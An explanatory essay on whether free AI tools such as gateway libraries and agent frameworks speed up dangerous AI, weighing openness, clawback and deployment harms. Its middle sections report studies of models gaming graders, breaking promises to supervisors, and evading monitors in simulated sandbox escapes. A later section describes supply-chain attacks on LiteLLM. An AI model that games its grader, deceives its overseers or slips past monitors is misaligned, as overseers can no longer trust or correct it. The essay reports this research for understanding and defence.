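If r is 0.02 and the work lasts five years, a group of ten is 6.6 times as likely to succeed as a person working alone when one idea is missing, and about 290 times as likely when three are missing. Each published idea lowers k, the number of missing ideas, for everyone else, so small groups that had almost no chance become real competitors. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out computing power, which small groups lack.

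He sees benefits in a closer race and wider access. A small group is less likely to keep the gains from AI for itself, and outsiders can examine a system for dangers that its makers, who want to believe it is safe, have missed. But he thinks a closer race raises the risk of human extinction.

Bostrom exempts some kinds of openness. He considers sharing safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and generally welcomes openness about a project's goals, values and governance. He thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may also intensify the race. So an open tool that tests models for dangerous behaviour would be exempt. *The case for AGI safety products*, by a staff member at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues that some such tools can be profitable and still make advanced AI safer.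 The line between exempt tools and others is hard to draw in practice, because software that catches an agent's mistakes makes the agent safer and also makes a bank more willing to buy it.

Bostrom also thinks that openness may do little harm if it comes early enough. If dangerous systems are a long way off, whatever a developer publishes now would have spread by the time they arrived anyway. This argument gets weaker as such systems come closer.

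His main worry applies more to some tools than to others. PyTorch and fine-tuning libraries give small developers some of what large ones have, so they narrow the technical gap. A gateway library contains no information about how to train a model, so it can intensify the race only by raising the commercial reward for being ahead.

### What happened to research after LLaMA

Bostrom had no data on whether openness speeds research. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, tried to measure this using LLaMA, a language model that Meta released to researchers in February 2023. Habibi compared the GitHub activity of language model researchers with that of programmers who did not work on AI. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the programmers' activity after the release from the change in the researchers' activity. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both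 groups equally, such as a holiday.

By this measure, the researchers became more active after the release. But OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, less than three weeks after LLaMA, and that could have excited the same people. Habibi therefore repeated the comparison with daily data from 30 days before LLaMA's release to 17 days after it. The effect was smaller, which Habibi had expected because the researchers' activity built up over the following weeks, but which could also mean that GPT-4 caused some of the later increase.

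A larger problem is that the researchers' activity had dropped noticeably before the release. If the cause was temporary, such as a conference deadline, their activity would have recovered without LLaMA, and the recovery would be wrongly counted as an effect of the release. ChatGPT had also come out three months earlier, and the interest it created would have affected language-model researchers much more than other programmers. Habibi makes no strong causal claim, and adds that even a precise estimate would have limited significance. GitHub activity is also a poor measure of progress, because fixing a typo and adding a new training method can each count as one contribution.

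Habibi's study still offers modest evidence that releasing a good model gives researchers more to do. Habibi suggests that each advance could lead to others. The risk argument needs this mechanism, but the study didn't trace the work far enough to show whether it improved frontier models. It also doesn't show what a tool would do, because LLaMA gave researchers something new to study, whereas a gateway library gives them easier access to models they could already use.

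### A model of who gains by opening

If openness helps rivals, it's odd that companies in a race choose it. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, use game theory to work out when a developer would. Each developer i chooses a value a_i, which is 1 if it opens its model and 0 if it doesn't. Its position in the race is

μ_i = d_i + δ_i·a_i + Σ Δ_ji·a_j,

where the sum covers all the other developers j. The term d_i is where the developer would stand if everybody stayed closed. If it opens its model, it gains δ_i from outside contributions, such as bug fixes and improvements, and from a better reputation, which helps it recruit. It gains Δ_ji whenever rival j opens. What each developer wants is to get as far ahead of its strongest rival as it can, or as little behind as possible, so its payoff is its own position minus the best position among the others.

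When everyone else is closed, a developer benefits from opening its model if it gains more than the best rival position improves. This tends to hold for developers that are behind, because the leaders have little to learn from them. In an invented example, A leads, C is behind, and either would gain five points by opening. C's model is worth two points to A and four to B, so C benefits from opening. A's model is worth 12 points to B and 30 to C, so A does not.

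| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All closed | 100 | 95 | 60 | 255 |
| Only C opens | 102 | 99 | 65 | 266 |
| Only A opens | 105 | 107 | 90 | 302 |

C gains by opening because its distance from the leader falls from 40 points to 37. A stays closed because opening would turn its five-point lead into a two-point deficit. C's decision also narrows the gap between A and B from five points to three. A developer that is far behind can therefore tighten the race between the leaders without catching up with them.

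Mladenovic and colleagues define the socially best outcome as the one with the most total progress, and suggest that governments might encourage some developers to open their models. By that standard the last row of the table is the best, but it is also the row in which all three developers are closest together, which is the situation Bostrom fears. The model has no term for safety, so it can't be used to decide which view is right. It also has no terms for customers or money, so it doesn't cover the path through revenue. Nobody has measured the gains it relies on, and the researchers warn that the results are very sensitive to them.

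The researchers also consider partial openness, where a_i can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and prove that the game then always has a stable outcome. A closed lab that gives away a tool is partly open in this sense. The model suggests that such a lab will publish whatever it expects to help itself more than its strongest rival, which may be why Anthropic published a connection standard but not its weights.

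### Founders who wondered whether to build

In *Should people build productizations of open source AI models?*, a co-founder of HoloAI describes having to apply these arguments to their own work. In early 2021, some users of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game run by a language model, were angry that it had begun banning people for sexual content. HoloAI's founders, who were almost out of money, built them an alternative on an open model from the research group EleutherAI. It encrypted what users wrote and didn't filter it, and it did better than anything else the founders had tried.

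They worked on it for about six months. Then, between December 2021 and April 2022, the co-founder went from seeing AI development as neutral research to seeing it as the worst thing a person could be doing. They stopped improving the site but left it online, and moved to a field unrelated to AI.

The co-founder still agrees with the move but is no longer sure that HoloAI was dangerous. The company never trained a foundation model, paid OpenAI nothing, took no customers from it, and published no code that anyone could use with other models. The remaining worry was that HoloAI raised risk indirectly, by competing with similar products that did pay OpenAI and so giving their makers a reason to improve.

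A gateway library fares worse than HoloAI on most of these points. Many of its users pay OpenAI or another lab, and its code exists only to work with other models. Its developer could reply that a library used with open models takes business from closed labs, but this is the profit argument again, and its strength depends on how labs pay for training.

The wider debate is about whether any AI start-up can be good for safety. In *What makes an AI startup net positive for safety*, a LessWrong discussion, a founder who had thought about it for three years reported getting opposite answers from different people, and sometimes from the same person a month apart. The top comment, by the user habryka, defends most start-ups and blames only a few companies that bet on building very powerful AI or on using AI to speed up AI research. Habryka doesn't think that Elicit, a research assistant, or Midjourney,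 an image generator, brings dangerous AI much closer, but concedes that such companies may draw investment into AI, and that this could be enough to make them harmful overall.

Another commenter first claimed that every for-profit company founded by safety-minded people had done more harm than good, then limited the claim to general-purpose frontier developers. The commenter now thought that narrow companies with almost no chance of speeding up the most advanced AI were probably beneficial. In 2026, a sceptic commenting on *AI safety needs startups* was "EXTREMELY wary" of safety companies because so many had failed to keep to their purpose. The post's author doubted that there were enough cases to show a pattern. The author accepted that Anthropic, founded for safety, was now speeding up frontier AI development, but cited in its favour its public stand on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

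Most of these judgements depend on what a company builds and what its founders will later be tempted to build. A free library earns no profits that could tempt its author, at least at first, but that can change. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell report that by 2022 Hugging Face, which gave away popular software for language models, was covering its costs by charging customers to train and run models. Neither side in the debate estimated how much investment a narrow product attracts, and habryka's concession depends on that amount.

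### Whether someone else would have built it

The programmer can also argue that if she doesn't publish her library, somebody else will publish one like it. This is quite plausible for gateway libraries, because LiteLLM already exists, companies sell similar services, and any developer who uses several models has a reason to write one.

If she is right, the effect of publishing is smaller than the library's popularity suggests. Suppose 1,000 firms a month build their first AI product with her library, and an equally good one would have appeared three months later. After those three months, 3,000 more firms have AI products than otherwise would, however many eventually use the library. If good alternatives already exist, the difference is close to zero. Such effects are hard to establish even for the best-known products, and people still disagree about how much ChatGPT shortened timelines.

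But the defence that adoption would have happened anyway applies to a library's benefits as much as its harms. Someone who publishes a library to cut the labs' profits, as Dukakis proposed, can't use that defence to dismiss the extra adoption and still take credit for the lower profits.

If a programmer declines to build an open tool, someone else will not always build it. Automated planning never got its equivalent of PyTorch, which had a team of full-time engineers behind it. Interviews by Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell suggest that small differences in convenience moved people from TensorFlow to PyTorch, so a better tool can still matter when others exist. Even if a rival would have built the same tool, publishing it first may free the rival to build something else, which may well be another AI tool.

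The HoloAI co-founder asked what the social consensus about such products should be, and a consensus would matter more than one person's decision. If enough developers declined to build tools that speed adoption, fewer would be left to build them instead. In practice, the developers most likely to decline are those who worry about safety, so the tools would still come, a little later, from developers who cared less about how people used them. Those developers would decide whether an agent framework asks for approval before it deletes files, or whether a gateway logs what each model did.

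## The argument that earlier adoption makes later progress safer

Critics of open tools count each day by which the tools bring dangerous AI closer as a day lost to safety work. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had helped start ARC Evals, argued that some of this time is regained later, when it is more useful. ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested what AI models could do. Publishing its results could attract investment to AI, and some people worried about safety saw this as a reason to keep them private. Christiano thought publication would lower risk overall, and made what he called a wild guess that the benefits were five to ten times the harm from the extra speed.

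Part of his reasoning was about language model agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task. The team's results might help developers build better agents, but he doubted this would do much harm. The argument therefore applies best to agent frameworks such as LangGraph, less well to gateway libraries, and least well to fine-tuning libraries.

### Weaker models and readable steps

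Christiano's example was AutoGPT, a free program that prompts a model to choose a step towards a goal, carries out the step and repeats. The model chooses steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly. He thought that even the models of 2023 would avoid a sub-plan that people found unacceptable. The developer also doesn't have to turn the goal into a score, so there is no score for the system to cheat on. Christiano thought that agents like this might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared, which means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

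Better agents also get more out of weaker models. A job that would need a very capable model working alone might be done by a weaker one that splits it into ten pieces, each of which a person can check. Christiano preferred using the weaker model because he thought complex models were more prone to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. Agents might also let weaker models do useful safety research, or do something alarming enough to make governments act, before the most dangerous models exist.

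Dukakis also wanted tools that let weaker models do more, but with the aim of cutting the labs' profits. Christiano's reason would hold even if the labs lost no profits, but it requires firms to use the tools in place of stronger models.

### Overhang and clawback

When Christiano wrote, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. He argued that if they were spending only millions on agents, there would be a large overhang, meaning unused potential that a small further effort could release quickly. Once agents became profitable, investment would rise sharply and AI systems, built on stronger models than those of 2023, would improve abruptly. Earlier work on agents would leave fewer easy gains for later.

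He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day. He was sympathetic to estimates of this later slowdown, called the clawback, from zero to 0.9 of a day.

Suppose useful agents would otherwise arrive on day 100 and dangerous AI on day 1,000. Early work on frameworks brings the agents forward to day 90. With a clawback of one half, dangerous AI arrives five days earlier, on day 995. People then have ten fewer days before useful agents arrive, but the time between the agents and dangerous AI grows from 900 days to 905.

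The clawback depends on the kind of progress. Speeding up everything by a day brings dangerous AI exactly one day closer, so Christiano reasoned that the average clawback must be zero. Neglected areas have a positive clawback because they can grow quickly later. Crowded areas have a negative one, so speeding them up by a day brings dangerous AI more than a day closer. He put software above zero and improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware well below it. Buying existing processors is different, because labs that bought every processor on sale would get an immediate boost but would then have to wait for the chipmaker TSMC to make more, and after that for new factories.

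An agent framework may therefore affect later progress in two ways. It uses up easy gains in agent design, which should slow later progress in that area. It also brings the labs customers, and if those customers' money pays for chip factories that nobody would otherwise have built, slower progress later may never offset that part of the speed-up.

### What a later day is worth

Christiano expected safety work to become more productive as AI became more powerful, because researchers could study failures in the laboratory and work on systems similar to the ones they feared. He guessed that an extra day at that stage would be about twice as valuable as one in 2023, and in many cases much more. Governments also respond to what AI can already do. He thought one extra day for policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two a few years earlier, and expected the value to double several more times.

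His guesses can be combined into a rule. Let c be the clawback from a one-day speed-up, and let r be the value of a later day compared with a day now. The speed-up loses one day now and returns c days worth r each, so its net value, measured in today's days, is

c·r − 1.

With his central guesses of c = 0.5 and r = 2, this is exactly zero. If r stays at 2 and c varies over his range, it runs from −1 to +0.8.

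| Clawback (c) | Later day worth the same (r = 1) | Worth twice as much (r = 2) | Worth four times as much (r = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The speed-up breaks even when r, the value of a later day relative to an earlier one, equals 1/c, where c is the clawback in days for each day of speed-up. A clawback of a quarter of a day therefore requires later days to be four times as valuable. If the clawback is zero or negative, the speed-up can't break even, however valuable later days are. Christiano had no measurements of either number, and modest changes in his guesses change whether the speed-up helps or harms overall.

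He called himself ambivalent about making agents better, and tentatively guessed that the effect was positive. But he would have hesitated to speed up agents on purpose, and would have strongly discouraged anyone from doing it for the sake of safety, because AI researchers were already looking for the same improvements. He noted that people had independently developed tools such as LangChain and AutoGPT several times. His view therefore doesn't support publishing an agent framework to make AI safer, though it gives programmers who publish one for other reasons grounds to worry less.

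### The same rule applied to slowing down

If speeding AI up by a day now slows later progress by c days, slowing it by a day now should likewise speed up later progress by c days. The net value of the delay is then 1 − c·r, which is also zero with Christiano's central guesses. This applies to Dukakis's plan to slow the labs by cutting their profits. While the labs were short of money, researchers elsewhere would keep publishing methods and chips would keep improving, so the labs could quickly make up some of the lost ground when investors returned. Anyone who uses clawback to defend faster adoption has to count it against a slowdown too.

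But the clawback c could differ between the two cases. If lower profits mainly stopped companies from paying for new chip factories, c could be negative, and a day's delay would be worth more than a day (1.4 days if c = −0.2 and r = 2). If lower profits mainly delayed the use of existing methods and processors, much of the gain would vanish when the money returned.

Overhang, the unused potential of AI models, came up in an argument over whether a developer should publish tools that help people work with models more efficiently. The developer thought this potential would inevitably come out, like water from a bursting dam. The critic agreed, but said the world would be in much more danger when it did, so tools that hastened this did harm. The critic assumed that delay would do little harm later on. The developer came to accept part of the critic's argument, pointing out that people playing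 with models had discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. About four years later, OpenAI trained the technique into its o1 model. If users' discoveries reach the labs this way, an open tool for building readable agents can show the labs what to build into their next models, which works against the hope that tools will make weaker models good enough.

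Christiano believed that if people had trained GPT-4 for $250 million in 2012, using more researchers and a larger number of worse computers, the risk today would be lower, because further scaling would have become prohibitively expensive and easier to regulate. But by 2023 he thought that speeding up AI as a whole did harm on balance, because society had begun to invest much more in understanding and adapting to the AI it had.

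He goes further in this direction in his November 2026 lectures, presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to do so when it matters most. This is compatible with the rule. If dangerous systems may be months away, a day now is about as valuable as a day later, so r is close to 1. At r = 1, a speed-up does harm whenever the clawback is less than a full day. The 2023 argument therefore gets weaker as dangerous systems come closer, even if its guess about clawback was right.

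The rule also adds up the value of earlier and later days as if they were independent, but Christiano now thinks that early security work determines whether anyone can use the later days at all.

### How labs now train agents

The sharpest criticism of Christiano's 2023 argument came from habryka, the LessWrong user who defended most AI start-ups. Habryka thought that splitting a task into readable parts improved performance on almost nothing, and that AutoGPT didn't work. Habryka expected labs to train agents end to end instead, letting them attempt long tasks in complicated environments and rewarding success, and considered this one of the worst ways to build agents that people could align with human intentions.

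Another commenter offered Voyager as an example, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well by writing code. Removing parts of the surrounding program one at a time had shown that they mattered. Habryka called this a good example but guessed that OpenAI would rely mostly on reinforcement learning if it wanted to solve the problem. Christiano expected end-to-end training to make at most a marginal difference.

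Habryka was right about the training. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* credits most of the last two years' progress to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A lab gives the model a task whose answer a program can check, has it try hundreds of times, and reinforces every step of the attempts that reach the right answer. Because the program checks only the answer, an attempt that reaches it by cheating is reinforced as much as one that does the work.

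Christiano was partly right about the outcome. He expected that even models trained end to end would reason in steps that people could at least superficially follow, break tasks into parts and use tools made for people. Agents in 2026 mostly work this way, so developers can use a second model to check an agent's reasoning and actions for problems.

In the comments he had also described a kind of reinforcement learning that he thought was much safer. An overseer, perhaps helped by AI assistants, judges a proposed action and the reasons for it, and the reward doesn't depend on what happens when the agent carries out the action. Verifiable rewards, by contrast, depend only on the result. He was confident that agents would not learn to cheat because he thought they would not need to be trained on verifiable rewards.

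An open agent framework can't restore that condition. It may divide a job into readable stages and record every call to outside software, but the model used in each stage was still trained by a lab. The record shows what the model did, but finding out why depends on the model's own reasoning being visible and honest.

### Evidence that training teaches models to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, the grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. A model that acts to get a high score from the grader and a model that acts as its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders.

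Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took two copies of the same model and trained each further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used documents because a capable model might recognise a direct instruction as a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

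The experiment used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations of trivial preferences, such as quotation mark style, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied.

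These figures measure what this kind of training produced before any safety training, so released products may behave much better. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that correcting the behaviour will be simple. A reward-seeking model that predicts its grader well gets as much reward as an honest one, so further training would not penalise it.

Selection can spread such a habit without anyone intending it. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, and in 20 of them it first works out what the checker looks for. Those 20 pass 80% of the time and the others 50%, so 56 answers pass, and 16 of them show the habit. If the next round simply copies the passing answers, the habit's share rises from 20% to about 29%. The Price equation from evolutionary biology gives the same result. In that equation, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by the average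 success rate, plus a term for how much the trait itself changes in transmission. Here the covariance is 0.048, the success rate is 0.56 and nothing changes in transmission, so the share rises by about 0.086, or 8.6 percentage points.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on features inside a language model. The experimenters measured the features at the model's twelfth layer and trained only the later layers, so training could not change the features of any given answer. They rewarded only correct answers. Over 20 training steps, the equation accurately accounted for how the features changed. This supports the mechanism, but the run was very short and the features were not tendencies to cheat.

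The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader will score highly helps on every type of task, while a trick suited to one type helps only on that type. In this model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. Van der Weij and colleagues similarly predict in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments.

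This could make adoption work against Christiano's hope. Demand for agents from customers in law, medicine and accounting gives the labs a reason to train on more kinds of tasks. Frameworks that make agents cheap to deploy add to that demand, though no one has measured by how much.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more encouraging finding. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. It cheated inventively at graded tasks, but behaved no worse than the ordinary model when nothing suggested a grade. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, though it would do such things if the researchers told it that it was being graded and made the grader visible.

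Training a model on good traits can also improve its behavior more broadly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness to its usual process, and the model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking.

By December 2026 the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated much less than some of their competitors. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark by the security start-up Gray Swan, which found reward hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for two Claude models. Models from several other developers, including Moonshot, had rates above 10%. Gray Swan warns that small rates add up because agents often have chances to cheat. An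 agent with 100 such chances in a day would cheat about once at OpenAI's rate and four times at Anthropic's.

These results complicate the preference for weaker models, because a less capable model is not necessarily better behaved. Moonshot makes some of the open-weight models that firms can switch to most cheaply through a gateway library. Switching to one of them may reduce dependence on frontier models but also increase cheating.

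### Reasoning that monitors cannot see

The 2023 commenters also disagreed about whether people would still be able to follow agents' reasoning by reading it. Habryka expected models to do more of their reasoning internally, and the reasoning they wrote down to reflect less accurately how they reached their answers. A later commenter thought this prediction had largely failed, because studies had found that models struggled to combine even two facts reliably without writing out the steps. The reply was that models already answer most questions without visible reasoning and need it only for the hardest ones.

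The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release, has since found evidence that supports habryka's view. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. In the technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

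This weakens the safety case for agent frameworks, because their logs show a monitor little more than the agent's actions. The frameworks still have some value, because they let a person require approval before the agent deletes a file, regardless of the model's reasoning.

### Whether progress speeds itself up

Christiano's hopes for readable agents failed, but his argument about timing does not depend on them. He wrote that he would feel ambivalent about speeding up agents even if they had no relevance to safety, because of overhang and the greater value of later time. Momentum could undermine this argument, because early success may attract money and talent that speed up every later stage, and AI systems may themselves do more of the research. The clawback, meaning the later time regained by speeding up now, would then be negative. If a day's speed-up now led to another 0.3 days of speed-up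 later, and later days were worth twice as much, the net value would be −1.6 present days.

Christiano knew of this objection in 2023 and thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it. He has since become less comfortable with his forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* as saying that things moved "way faster than I anticipated". Christiano cites data from METR and Anthropic that are consistent with the pace of AI progress roughly doubling in six to twelve months, despite diminishing returns and shortages of computing power.

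If the clawback were large, a doubling after years of heavy investment would be surprising. That doesn't refute the idea, because nobody can observe the pace of progress in a world where companies had neglected agents until 2026. In that world, AI systems capable of research might have found the easy gains in agent design within weeks, just when mistakes were most dangerous. Automating research could therefore make it riskier to leave an overhang, as well as letting each advance speed up the next. Christiano thought in 2023 that automated research would make later time both more valuable and harder to get back, and that these effects cancelled out.

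The data also cover AI progress as a whole, whereas Christiano's clawback of one half applied to work on agents. A gateway library affects progress mainly by bringing in customers, and he gave no clawback for that.

### Learning by using AI

Commercial adoption might also make later progress safer without changing when dangerous AI arrives. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They want institutions to reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. RAND (2026), a policy research organisation, wants resilience to be the central goal of AI policy and defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

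If institutions change slowly, there is a case for starting early. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters this year can find out which errors its staff miss, who is responsible for them and how to carry on when the system fails, before it considers a stronger system that recommends treatment. A free library lowers the cost of starting, and a gateway library lets the hospital switch models if one turns out to be faulty.

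Narayanan and Kapoor set out the background to this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (AI Snake Oil, 2025). They distinguish AI methods, applications and adoption, which advance at different speeds, and expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. In these terms, most open tools speed up applications and adoption more than methods. A tool that sped up only applications and adoption would give institutions experience without bringing stronger models closer, but spending by the customers it attracts also funds work on methods.

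Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when people treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Early experience with AI helps less if much more advanced systems arrive soon. Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, within a year if developers do not slow down. If that happens, a hospital that adopts AI now would get one year of practice with systems quite unlike the ones that follow. Kapoor and colleagues expect open-ended work to remain much harder for AI than work with checkable answers. They report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote in their tests. If they are right, institutions have longer to learn,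 and the lessons will stay useful.

Experience with AI can also give adopters false confidence. A model that behaves well when it detects signs that someone will check its work may perform well at a hospital for two years and then fail when the checks stop. A hospital that has reorganised itself around AI may also find it harder to stop using it or refuse the next version, even though it is more familiar with the technology. Nobody can yet compare how early and late adopters cope with the most dangerous systems.

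### Whether anyone would use the extra time

Christiano places a high value on later days, assuming that people will use them well. He considered the objection that most useful policy work comes from a few altruists who won't work much harder as the danger grows. He didn't find it very plausible, because the quantity and quality of such work had already risen.

Later events partly support his view. Højmark and colleagues could trace reward-seeking through a real training run only because a lab had built a model that showed it, and the UK institute's testers needed capable agents in order to learn how monitoring fails. Researchers could not have done either study in 2020. But according to the 2026 lectures, the field still has no dependable remedy. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and Christiano thinks none of the available fixes can be relied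 on yet.

He also doubts that a lab could safely wait. If it built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance that someone would steal the system or the methods behind it. Mowshowitz adds that the lab would then be tied with a rival even less able to proceed safely. Days gained then might be worth less than days now. If r is one half and the clawback is still one half, speeding up AI by a day has a net value of −0.75.

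Open tools can affect r as well as c. If easy switching between models intensifies the race, as Bostrom feared openness would, each lab will have less freedom to stop and test. Customers often adopt an agent framework and a gateway library together. The framework may return a few days through clawback, while the gateway library makes it harder for any lab to use those days for safety work.

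## The argument that wider deployment does direct harm

The arguments about profits, investment and timing all depend on how labs, investors and governments respond to open tools. Wider deployment could do harm even if none of them responded, because more systems could fail and more criminals could afford to use AI. These risks mostly involve accidents and misuse of today's systems, so there are recorded incidents to examine as well as theory.

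### Planted code in shared libraries

A flaw in a popular library, or malicious code that an attacker inserts into it, reaches every program that uses the library. Gateway libraries make good targets because they hold the keys to a firm's accounts with several AI companies and often run alongside its cloud logins and database passwords. In 2026, attackers twice inserted malicious code into one of them, LiteLLM.

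The first attack came in March. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces it to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a free security scanner. That compromise exposed a token, a kind of password for publishing software, which the attackers used to release versions of LiteLLM that copied keys and passwords from any computer that installed them. PyPI received the first complaint after 79 minutes and blocked the versions a little over an hour later. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites a lower count of 46,996 by Daniel Hnyk, which covers only 46 minutes.

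The attack was discovered partly by luck. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) explains that a bug in the malware made it start endless copies of itself until the computer crashed. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) credits Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, with finding the cause. More careful attackers might have gone unnoticed for longer.

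Many victims may never have chosen LiteLLM themselves, since Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on it, 88% of which would have accepted the malicious versions. The full extent took months to emerge. In August the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The archive shows that data connected with these companies leaked, but not that anyone broke into their systems.

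The second attack, on 21 October, began with an ordinary mistake. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that in May the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October an attacker used it to get into the tool and take a token that gave control of LiteLLM's code repositories. The attacker then triggered the malicious release from one engineer's account and approved it from another's, which got around the requirement for a second person's approval. The security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

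Attackers also targeted tools for building agents. In September they planted malicious code in MemOS, which gives agents a memory, and SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports that one of its plugins exposed what users typed to their agents. Tensorlake lets developers run agents in isolated environments, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) that the isolation did not protect developers, because the malicious code ran on their own machines during installation. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) reports that after PyPI removed a malicious version of the package, the attackers published another two minutes later.

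| Tool and date (2026) | What failed | Downloads of the malicious version | Time until caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Token exposed through another open tool | 47,000 to 119,000 | 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI, Willison |
| Tensorlake, 8 October | Unconfirmed, possibly stolen publishing credentials | About 13, at its average rate | About 11 minutes | Mishcon de Reya |
| LiteLLM, 21 October | Exposed key that nobody cancelled | About 49,000 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Martin, Help Net Security |
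| Microsoft Agent Framework, 17 November | Attackers gained access to the publishing account | About 150 | 31 minutes, then about 8 | TechRadar |

The number of people exposed depends mostly on how popular the tool is. The programmer's new gateway library would be a poor target while few people used it, but a better one with each firm that adopted it. If those firms had written their own connections to AI companies, they would hold the same keys, but an attacker would have to break into each firm separately.

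### Inexperienced firms with agents

Connection standards such as the Model Context Protocol make it easy to give an agent access to email, customer records or payments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in August 2026 that agents can do things nobody intended or approved, and that the risk grows with their autonomy. It advises limiting what agents can reach, monitoring them and keeping the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). A bank has staff to do this, but a ten-person firm that set up its first agent in an afternoon may not know that it should.

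Free tools also make it easier to avoid scrutiny, because nobody has to approve a purchase. According to techUK's summary, *NCSC Annual Review*, the NCSC's concerns include "shadow AI", meaning staff use of unapproved AI tools.

LiteLLM's October incident shows how hard it is to predict how these tools will interact. The company's internal copy of its gateway was open to the public internet. The coding agent Claude Code sometimes puts a user's access token into a reply, and a gateway that records replies then stores the token in its logs. LiteLLM believes the attacker took the tokens from those logs. If the company that writes the gateway overlooked this, a less experienced firm probably would too.

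Harm can grow faster than adoption if the new adopters are less experienced. Suppose 10,000 firms run agents and 1% of them have a serious incident each year, for a total of 100 incidents. Free tools then bring in 5,000 such newcomers with a 3% rate, which add 150 incidents. The number of firms has risen by 50% and the number of incidents by 150%. To bring the total back to 100, the tools would need safeguards that cut every firm's rate by 60%. Nobody has published real rates for firms with and without open tools, so it isn't known how much more accident-prone newcomers are, if at all.

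### Cheap adaptation and small hardware

Free software has also made it cheaper to adapt an open-weight model for criminal use. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues described this danger early in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023). They cite a method, now built into the PEFT library, that reduces the number of parameters to train by a factor of about 10,000. When developers also store the model's weights less precisely, the memory required falls 15-fold.

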